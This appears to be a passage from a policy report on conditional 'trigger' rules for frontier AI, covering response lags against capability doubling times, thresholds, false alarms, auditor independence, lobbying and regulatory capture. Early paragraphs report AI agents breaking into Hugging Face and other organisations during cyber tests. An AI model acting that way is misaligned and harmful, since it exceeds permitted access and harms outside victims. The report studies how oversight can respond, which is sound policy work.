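| Implementation | Illinois enacts SB 315, July 2026 | Its audits become mandatory, 2028 | At least 17 months | At least 4 |
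| Legislation and implementation | The Commission proposes the EU AI Act, April 2021 | It can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, August 2026 | 64 months | 16 |

The attack on Hugging Face came to light quickly because it had a victim who noticed it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's independent investigation followed on 26 August, according to the date in METR's *Featured Research*.

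Anthropic's case is less comforting because, according to the analysis on Mondaq, it discovered that its models had broken into three organisations only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own cyber tests. Without that disclosure, the delay might have been much longer. The Medicare portal shows another delay, between an event and when a government learns of it, and an incident-based trigger cannot fire during either delay.

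METR took 12 weeks to complete its assessment, even with unusual access, and Anthropic's models changed in the meantime. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. An assessor working at this speed will often describe a model that the company has already replaced.

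The executive order was fast by the standards of government. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, links it to the alarm over Mythos, which could find thousands of flaws in software the internet depends on. But agencies still had two months to develop their measure of cyber capability, and the scheme was voluntary, so the order's speed is weak evidence of how soon a government could impose binding duties.

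Legislation takes most of the time. The 15 months for SB 53 followed almost eight months of debate on a similar bill, and the EU's 64 months include long periods that the law gave companies to prepare. If a legislature began only when a model crossed the threshold, and moved as fast as California, the lag would be 27 months, made up of the 12 in the earlier example and 15 for legislation. At a four-month doubling time, capability would grow more than a hundredfold in that period. Transformer warned of such a lag during the debate over SB 1047, imagining that legislation would take 24 months after a model crossed a tripwire. At the same doubling time, the tripwire would have to be at 2.5 hours to leave 24 months before models reached 160 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 2.5 hours in 2025, on METR's central estimate.

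### The case that triggers would be late

The first worry is that a model could advance without outsiders seeing it. Under SB 53, companies send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that the law does not define which changes to a system would require an update between summaries. The EU requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what is material. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. A developer that retrains an internal model every few weeks could take it well past a threshold between two reports without breaking a rule.

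Even with access, the signals are hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work. In a poll on Anthropic's chat system, staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company to the same degree.

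The third problem is that people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, and Anthropic provides a clear example. Its policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a threshold. Its public risk report in August 2026 acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidential version was less certain. That version gave a central estimate just below two but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

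Three months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR personally thought the company had crossed its line for dramatic acceleration. On the day of the review, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). By then almost four months had passed since 15 July, about one doubling, and where the company stood was still unresolved.

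This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error is consistent with either answer, and any threshold will produce such cases because models must pass through nearby values to cross it. The dispute also had a precedent in May, when METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

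People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept expanding by about 25% a year. Officials who make this mistake about AI will act late even if they have good data.

### The case that they would be in time

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a capable model does little until people reorganise their work around it, so its effects come years after the test result. Current data from inside AI companies partly support this view. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involve writing code to run models for users, and the company says people remain central to its research. McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important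 contributions to training on its own.

If Naam's 16 minutes are the right starting point, there is also far more time, because reaching 160 hours would take about nine doublings. That is three years at a four-month pace and longer at the slower pace he sees. A trigger based on real work rather than tests could then remain inactive for a long time without putting anyone at risk.

Slow diffusion protects well against dangers that depend on many people adopting AI, such as mass unemployment. It protects much less against the theft of a model's weights, or against a developer using AI to build better AI, because a single organisation can do either. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, for example, did not depend on anyone adopting them.

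A better reason for optimism is that preparation can greatly shorten the lag. The Commerce Department cut off Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch because it already had a legal power it could use, though one poorly suited to the purpose. California took 15 months to put a law in place. Cutting the lag from 27 months to 12 helps as much as lengthening the doubling time from four months to nine, since in both cases capability doubles only three times before the response arrives.

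Triggers can also be designed to fire early. Anthropic and OpenAI applied their first strong safeguards when they could no longer rule out a danger. If a regulator did the same, some of the lag would pass before the danger existed. But those safeguards were cheap, and nobody has yet shown that a company or a government would impose an expensive restriction based on the same sort of evidence.

The pessimists therefore seem to have the better case on automated AI research, where the signal is ambiguous, internal to the developer and tied to its interests. The optimists have the better case on misuse of released models, provided the law and the safeguards are already in place.

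### How long a halt can help

Even a trigger that fires in time delays access to a dangerous capability only for a limited time, because other developers catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the best models by about three months on average, and Kapoor and Narayanan give a similar estimate of at most a few months. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, a halt at the leading developers no longer prevents people from obtaining it.

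The time left to respond depends on when someone notices the danger. Suppose a company releases a model, a researcher finds a dangerous capability the same day, and an assessment takes 12 weeks. If open-weight models are three months behind, officials would confirm the danger about a week before those models caught up. If the assessment were done before release, officials would have the full three months to respond. Testing before release is therefore much more useful than equally careful testing later.

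Three months is long enough to warn software companies and let them fix the worst flaws a model can find, but too short to replace a hospital network's old computer systems or build a secure data centre. A halt on a capability is useful only if somebody uses the time, so a law that provides for one should also specify who must do what during it.

The measured lag could understate or overstate the real gap. It is based on public releases, so it understates the lead of a company that withholds its best model for several months. Open-weight developers also learn from the leaders, sometimes by training on their models' answers, so a halt might slow the followers as well. But the lag is an average, and open-weight models are closer than that in some areas. A regulator would have to measure the gap for the specific capability it was worried about.

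None of this weakens a halt on a model that is misbehaving, which helps no matter how good other people's models are.

### Buying time, and the price in false alarms

The simplest remedy is to leave a safety margin by setting the threshold well below the danger level. The 20-hour threshold in the example is an eighth of the 160-hour danger level. If T turns out to be seven months instead of four, models will take 21 months to go from 20 hours to 160, but the strict rules will take effect after 12 months and burden developers for nine months before they are needed. If progress stalls at 100 hours, the alarm was false, and only the exit clause will end the restrictions.

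A margin for measurement error would have to be larger. To allow for a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, the threshold would have to fall from 20 hours to about 9. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded that in June 2026 even on the strictest scoring, so the process of introducing the strict rules would already have begun. A hedger may think that is right, but a sceptic would object, with some justification, that rules promised as conditional were in effect immediate.

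A second remedy is to fire the trigger when the current reading, projected forward over the response lag, reaches the danger level. The threshold for the current reading would then fall when progress speeds up and rise when it slows. Small errors in the doubling time, T, do little harm, since cutting it from 4 months to 3.6 lowers the threshold only from 20 hours to 16. The choice of data matters far more. If the acceleration METR found at Anthropic carried over fully to time horizons, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about 2.1 months and the threshold would fall to about 3 hours. The trigger would then fire on internal data but not on public data, even if both were collected honestly.

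A law could rely on expert forecasters instead of a projected trend, but their views can change abruptly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November he and all his colleagues thought it would probably arrive during 2027. A trigger set to fire when forecasters expected this within two years would not have fired in August but would have by November, mainly because of one largely redacted report about one company. Forecasters should update on new evidence, and they may be right. But if METR's estimate proves too high, it will have been a false alarm. The forecasters also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

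Forecasts of what rules a technology will need have an even worse record. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Forecasts are safer grounds for testing earlier and preparing safeguards than for imposing detailed rules.

Continuous reporting shortens the wait for the next measurement from months to days. OpenAI says governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It has also proposed that companies share how well their models predict text during the first stage of training, and use this to help pace the industry, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. McCandlish argues that placing outside evaluators in the companies would do for the public what METR did at Anthropic. An evaluator already there could also skip much of the 12-week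 assessment.

More frequent testing produces more false alarms. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 19% with four tests and 93% with weekly tests. These figures are based on independent errors, but repeated tests of similar models would share many of their errors, so the real rate would be lower. To reduce false alarms, the regulator could require a second test before acting. Waiting three months for that test would lower the safe threshold from 20 hours to 12. Getting it within two weeks would lower the threshold only to about 18, which is much better as long as the second test uses different tasks and does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

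The last remedy is a response that starts automatically and stays in force while officials assess the result. This eliminates the delay from deciding whether to respond, and most of the delay from implementation if the developer has prepared the safeguards beforehand. It also puts extra safeguards in place during any dispute at the threshold, so Anthropic and its reviewers could have argued about the 1.97 figure for months while those safeguards were in force.

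When the response is automatic, every false alarm costs money. In the earlier illustration, a halt costs $50 million a day and would prevent $10 billion in damage, so a two-week halt costs $700 million and is worth ordering only if the chance of danger is above 7%. Keeping an unreleased model off outside networks for two weeks would cost far less, so much weaker evidence would justify it.

Together, continuous reporting, safeguards prepared in advance and an automatic first step might cut a year's lag to three months or less, although no government has yet built such a system. With a three-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the safe threshold would rise from 20 hours to 95, so regulators would have much better evidence by the time the trigger fired. A shorter lag therefore reduces both the false alarms that concern sceptics and the missed alarms that concern hedgers.

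### The speed at which triggers fail

A conditional rule needs room between what models can do today and what would make them dangerous. If there is too little room, a threshold low enough to be safe is one that models have already crossed. The response arrives in time only if

L < T × log2(danger level / current level),

where the logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Suppose the best models stand at 20 hours, slightly beyond the point at which METR's older tests became unreliable, and danger begins at 160. Three doublings remain, so the lag must be shorter than three times T.

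With a lag of one year, the approach fails if the doubling time is four months or less, which is about the present pace. A six-month lag would work until the doubling time fell to two months, and a three-month lag until it fell to one month. If a legislature still has to pass its law, the lag is 27 months, and the approach would work only with a doubling time of more than nine months, which is longer than any recent estimate.

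These limits depend heavily on the danger level. If it is 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, more than six doublings remain, and a one-year lag is short enough unless the doubling time falls below about 1.8 months. If it is 40 hours, only one doubling remains, and even a six-month lag is already too long. Nobody knows the danger level, so people who agree about everything else may disagree about whether it is already too late for a trigger.

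If growth accelerates, the room would run out sooner than a fixed T suggests. If each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, a doubling time of four months falls to one month after 15 months. Limits on chips, electricity and experiments would soon slow such growth, but it could overtake a regulator before then. With a doubling time of one month, three doublings would occur between quarterly tests, and the only protections that mattered would be those already in force: secure weights, tests before release, and safeguards that start automatically.

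## Whether triggers resist capture

Even a trigger fast enough to matter may fail to fire because the company it would bind has influenced the people who run it, or may fire because an official wants to hurt that company. Both are regulatory capture, the bending of a rule or regulator to serve the regulated or the powerful instead of the public. Triggers are unusually exposed to capture because so much can depend on one decision, such as whether a model passed a particular test, and anyone who wants to change the outcome knows which decision to influence.

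### The evidence on capture in AI policy

Scholars disagree about how much influence counts as capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That would include a developer pointing out a mistake in a draft law. A narrower definition requires that the influence harm the public, which is harder to prove. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes without being the result of capture. A good threshold, for example, might suit both the developer and the public.

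According to *Law Proofing the Future*, three features of AI make capture more likely: the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. The knowledge gap is the most serious of these for triggers, because triggers depend on the information that developers hold.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine companies' control of information. The interviews show how a small group of experts thinks influence works, not how often it succeeds.

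The concern about academics has some support. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for big technology companies or received money from them. It also warns that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation long after it was needed. Companies could misuse a trigger in the same way, since "wait until the indicator moves" is a respectable reason to do nothing. But unlike an open-ended call for more research, a trigger with a published threshold specifies how much evidence is enough.

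Tran and colleagues tested for "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by flooding the regulator with technical material. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little sign of information capture.

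This is reassuring about public comments, but it doesn't cover private meetings, and a company that can speak to an official directly has less need of written comments. Earlier research on whether comments change rules is mixed. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but a study of 854 federal rules found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

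### Where pressure can enter

The table covers a trigger's stages from design to repeal. Each example shows pressure or a conflict of interest, but none proves capture in the narrow sense.

| Decision | How someone could bend it | Documented AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the indicator and threshold | Push for a line that one's own models stay under | France and Germany wanted a higher EU compute threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies |
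| Measuring | Let developers test themselves, or choose and pay the tester | California's legislature dropped a yearly outside audit from SB 53 |
| Declaring the threshold crossed | Settle a close call in one's own favour | Anthropic put its research speed-up just below its own threshold, while METR found it plausible that the company had crossed it |
| Designing the response | Weaken what must follow | Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause |
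| Delaying or repealing | Persuade a higher authority to cancel the rule | AI companies asked Congress to block state AI laws |
| Firing without good reason | Punish a disfavoured company | The Defense Department's supply-chain designation of Anthropic, which a judge called retaliatory |
| Refusing to fire | Protect a favoured company | None |

No company is known to have secretly persuaded a legislature to adopt an indicator that its own models would not trip. This is weak evidence that triggers resist capture, because legislatures have written so few of them. Companies' open attempts to influence the rules are ordinary lobbying. For instance, Anthropic's draft federal bill would apply only to the largest developers and would override some state laws, as Baker Botts explains.

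The record is clearest on measurement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI auditors, lists several bills that once required independent audits. Legislators removed the requirement from SB 53 and from a law on companion chatbots before passing them. The committee quotes trade groups that called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent", and it thinks the lack of standards for auditors was the main obstacle. The objection is fair but also convenient, because the profession is unlikely to develop until someone is required to hire auditors.

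SB 813 changed considerably in the legislature. The June 2026 version would have created a seven-member commission, with two seats for AI businesses, to write minimum and advanced safety standards. Auditors would have checked whether an AI system complied with the law or met the advanced standard. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI. The final law has no such commission or advanced standard, and its auditors assess the internal controls a company needs to comply, so a company with excellent controls could still have a dangerous model. But the chamber's point about expertise was reasonable, and the industry also lost its two guaranteed seats, so it would be unfair to call the whole revision capture.

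### Lobbying and elections in 2026

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying from July to September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Nvidia declared $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but a watchdog group puts the total at $7.5 million, and the companies use different accounting methods. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's spending almost tripled from a year earlier to $3.53 million and OpenAI's almost doubled to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

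Some lobbying by AI companies had nothing to do with safety rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), thinks companies have lobbied as much for government support of the industry as against regulation.

These lobbying sums are small compared with what a trigger could cost. In the earlier illustration, a halt costs a developer and its users $50 million a day. Anthropic's lobbying spending for the third quarter equals about one hour of that cost. If a trigger came close to firing, companies would have good reason to spend far more than they do now.

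They and their backers already spend more on elections, through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to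 Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not pay for election campaigns.

The two networks fought mostly over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost.

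So the money bought little in 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The spending may still have scared other legislators out of writing such bills, which election results cannot show. The campaigns also did little to test what voters think about AI. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned advertisements about the economy and immigration that might not mention AI.

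In the Bores race, his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, which contradicts one campaigner's complaint to Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. But the main backer of Public First, the network calling for stricter rules, was Anthropic, which would have to obey them. It will also be capture if Public First's candidates write a law that suits Anthropic better than it suits the public.

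### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

California and Illinois both passed laws in 2026 that could provide outside assessors for a trigger. Governor Newsom signed California's two bills on 9 September. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state from 2029. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports.

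AB 1405 sets fairly strict independence rules for AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for its subject at the developer. CalMatters reports that an auditor may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, and that auditing firms may not punish employees who blow the whistle.

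Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states this explicitly. It also lets verification organizations charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. An audit can help a company in court, since it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can therefore weigh the fee against the possible legal benefit and choose whether to have an audit and who does it.

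Illinois requires yearly audits of large frontier developers. According to Mondaq, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor's fee presumably does not count as one, since the developer hires the auditor. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, and state officials can ask for the full version. The report must disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest and how their firm manages them.

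These rules deal with bribes and divided loyalties but not with an auditor's incentive to keep a client. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years if relations stay friendly. A harsh report then puts $20 million at risk, even though the contract doesn't tie payment to the findings. The auditor could not easily replace the client, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers in the world. It would help if the state assigned auditors and paid them from a fund to which all developers contributed, so that auditors would not lose income by writing harsh reports.

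Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators. The evaluators would see unredacted risk reports, publish their own reviews, and say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. This is stronger than anything in the Illinois or California laws, but it remains a proposal.

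A trigger depends as much on what the audit measures as on the auditor's independence. Someone has to measure what the model can do, and none of these state laws requires that; even the Illinois audits only check compliance.

### Why developers support some of these laws

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315. When Newsom signed the two California bills, OpenAI said it supported both and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

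On a generous reading, the developers want workable rules. They face similar demands from several states, and one predictable system is cheaper to comply with than three. A law that binds competitors also lets a careful company spend money on safety without falling behind. Anthropic gave this reason for wanting collective rules when it weakened its own. The revenue thresholds support this reading, since most of the burden in Illinois falls on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and small rivals are exempt from the audit.

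A more suspicious reading is that developers support laws that require what they already do. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to meet the requirements of all three states. The company's endorsement of state laws also seems inconsistent with large donations by its president, Brockman, to a network that wants to override those laws and that campaigned against a co-author of the RAISE Act. Brockman gave the money personally, so this may reflect a disagreement inside the company rather than a strategy.

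Both readings probably contain some truth, and legislators do not have to decide what a company really wants. It is more useful to look at whether a developer supports provisions that would burden it. By that standard, Anthropic's proposals for independently funded evaluators and its chief executive's call for government power to block unsafe releases count in its favour, though its draft bill's limits on who could halt a model, and on what grounds, count somewhat against it. OpenAI's support for California's voluntary audits is weak evidence either way, because they do not require it to do anything.

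The claim that big companies want rules to crush small ones applies less well to frontier AI than to many industries, at least while thresholds exempt small developers. It would apply better if a trigger imposed a security standard that took years to meet. The leading developer would meet it first, then benefit when a competitor reached the threshold six months later and had to stop. A legislature could reduce this advantage by publishing the standard early and helping smaller developers meet it.

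### When the government is the problem

Mehta points out that proposals for AI governance rarely consider the regulator as a threat. An office that collects reports on dangerous capabilities could use them to spy on companies, push them to cooperate with intelligence services, or retaliate against those out of favour. Even a voluntary reporting scheme carries this risk, because a later government could make it compulsory.

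This worry became practical in 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while the White House reportedly only asked OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, according to Kommersant's *FT*, a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting. The models may have posed different risks, or the companies may have had different relations with the administration. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government had no published standard to apply to both. A trigger with a public threshold would have made any difference in treatment easier to see.

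An official who spares a favoured company is much harder to detect. Nobody has documented such a case in AI, but when officials don't activate a trigger, there is no order to challenge in court and often no record. Kommersant also mentions reports that the Trump administration had discussed taking stakes in leading AI companies. If it did take them, the government would lose money each time its regulator restricted one of those companies. A law should at least bar the officials who manage such shares from any decision about a trigger.

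Public anger can add to the pressure. Wiblin expects that after a severe enough incident, voters and politicians may see interfering with AI companies as desirable in itself. An official with vaguely defined powers could then shut down an unpopular company that had nothing to do with the incident.

### Automatic or discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger leaves officials nothing to decide once the threshold is reached, so lobbying them at that point is pointless. But it gives the developer a reason to game the indicator. The invented law on network break-ins, for example, is triggered when a model completes 25 of 50 tasks. A model might complete 27 with plenty of computing power but only 23 without it. A developer that controls how much computing power the test allows could then avoid the trigger by limiting it.

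An official with discretion could ignore the 23 and act on what the model can really do. She could also ignore a 27 because the developer has friends in her party or because she hopes to work for it one day. An automatic rule would prevent a dishonest official from ignoring the 27, but it works only if the number is sound.

Mehta proposes using averages over several months to set the ordinary level of safeguards, which would make manipulating any single result less useful. A sufficiently dangerous test result would still tighten safeguards at once. Mehta also wants developers to help set the thresholds so that they accept them as legitimate. Developers have knowledge that a regulator needs, but their influence would be hardest to trace in this decision. They could instead give evidence in public and let others choose the thresholds.

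One design, drawn from banking, is an automatic minimum response that officials may strengthen but not waive. This protects well against favouritism, because a friendly official cannot stop the first response. A hostile official can still add to it, so the additions need their own limits, such as a short expiry date and a judge's approval for any extension.

### Which defences are worth having

Independent measurement matters most, because every later decision depends on it. The assessor should choose the tasks, the computing budget and the scoring method, and should keep some tasks secret. The method and the results should be public, with details removed only where they would help an attacker. If the developer decides what to redact, someone else should be able to say publicly that it has removed too much.

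A duty to explain inaction may achieve little on its own, as bank supervisors' loose use of the Basel buffer formula suggests. It works better when combined with a default, like the 14-day rule in the hypothetical law on network break-ins.

Whistleblowers can reveal what tests miss, such as an instruction to run them with a smaller budget. California, New York and Illinois protect employees of frontier developers who report certain dangers, and AB 1405 extends some protection to auditors' staff. But few employees may know how a company configured a particular test. Whistleblowers also tend to report a problem only after somebody has distorted the result.

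Mehta adds several measures against both kinds of capture. Officials would have to disclose their private meetings and wait before taking jobs with developers. The law would limit what the government may do with companies' data, and reports would leave out model weights and users' information. These measures seem sensible and not very burdensome, although waiting periods could make it harder to hire the few people who understand frontier models.

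Several assessors are harder to capture than one, but the voting rule matters. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of capturing any given assessor, and each assessor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The table shows three arrangements, assuming that assessors err independently.

| Who must report danger | Chance that the developer silences the trigger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
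| A single assessor | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 14% |
| At least two of three | 10% | 0.7% |

Any one of the three assessors could trigger less disruptive safeguards, such as keeping an unreleased model off outside networks, while a halt could require two. Requiring two would also make it harder for one hostile official to shut down a company. The real figures would be worse if all three assessors relied on the same developers for access or income.

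Having several regulators also protects against capture, though they duplicate some work. If federal regulators favor a developer, California can still act. A federal law that overrides the states would remove that protection by leaving the industry only one regulator to influence. If Congress wants uniform duties, it could override conflicting state rules and still let state officials enforce the federal ones.

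### Triggers compared with fixed rules and no rules

Without binding rules, a company does not need to capture a regulator, because it already decides for itself. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a current example of the alternative to legislation. Infobae reports that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed to regulate their own development through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts this preference for self-regulation with the laws California was passing at the same time.

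The accord may do some good, because outside audits of all six companies would give auditors experience and produce records that a later law could use. But press accounts describe no measured condition that would trigger a stricter duty, and a company that disliked an auditor's findings could ignore them without legal penalty. The accord also gives legislators who oppose regulation a reason to say that the problem is under control. The absence of AI-specific rules also does not protect companies from the government. Officials used procurement and export law against Anthropic.

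A fixed rule is open to capture mainly when legislators write it and when officials enforce it. Its costs start at once and may fall hardest on small companies. Mehta calls this a compliance moat, because only large laboratories can afford to comply. A dormant trigger spares small companies until they build something dangerous. It also attracts less opposition at first, since few companies will fight hard over a burden they may never bear.

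A trigger-based law delays the political fight until a developer is near the threshold and has a lot of money at stake. By then the law has passed, so opponents must repeal it, which is harder than blocking a vote. This is an advantage for the public, but a developer that can influence the assessor can avoid the restrictions without a repeal.

A simple fixed rule therefore resists capture better than a trigger does. If the law requires developers to secure model weights to a stated standard, an inspector only has to check that they meet it, and nobody has to decide whether the danger has arrived. Duties that cost little are not worth postponing anyway, so a legislature can make them permanent and avoid the contest over indicators and assessors.
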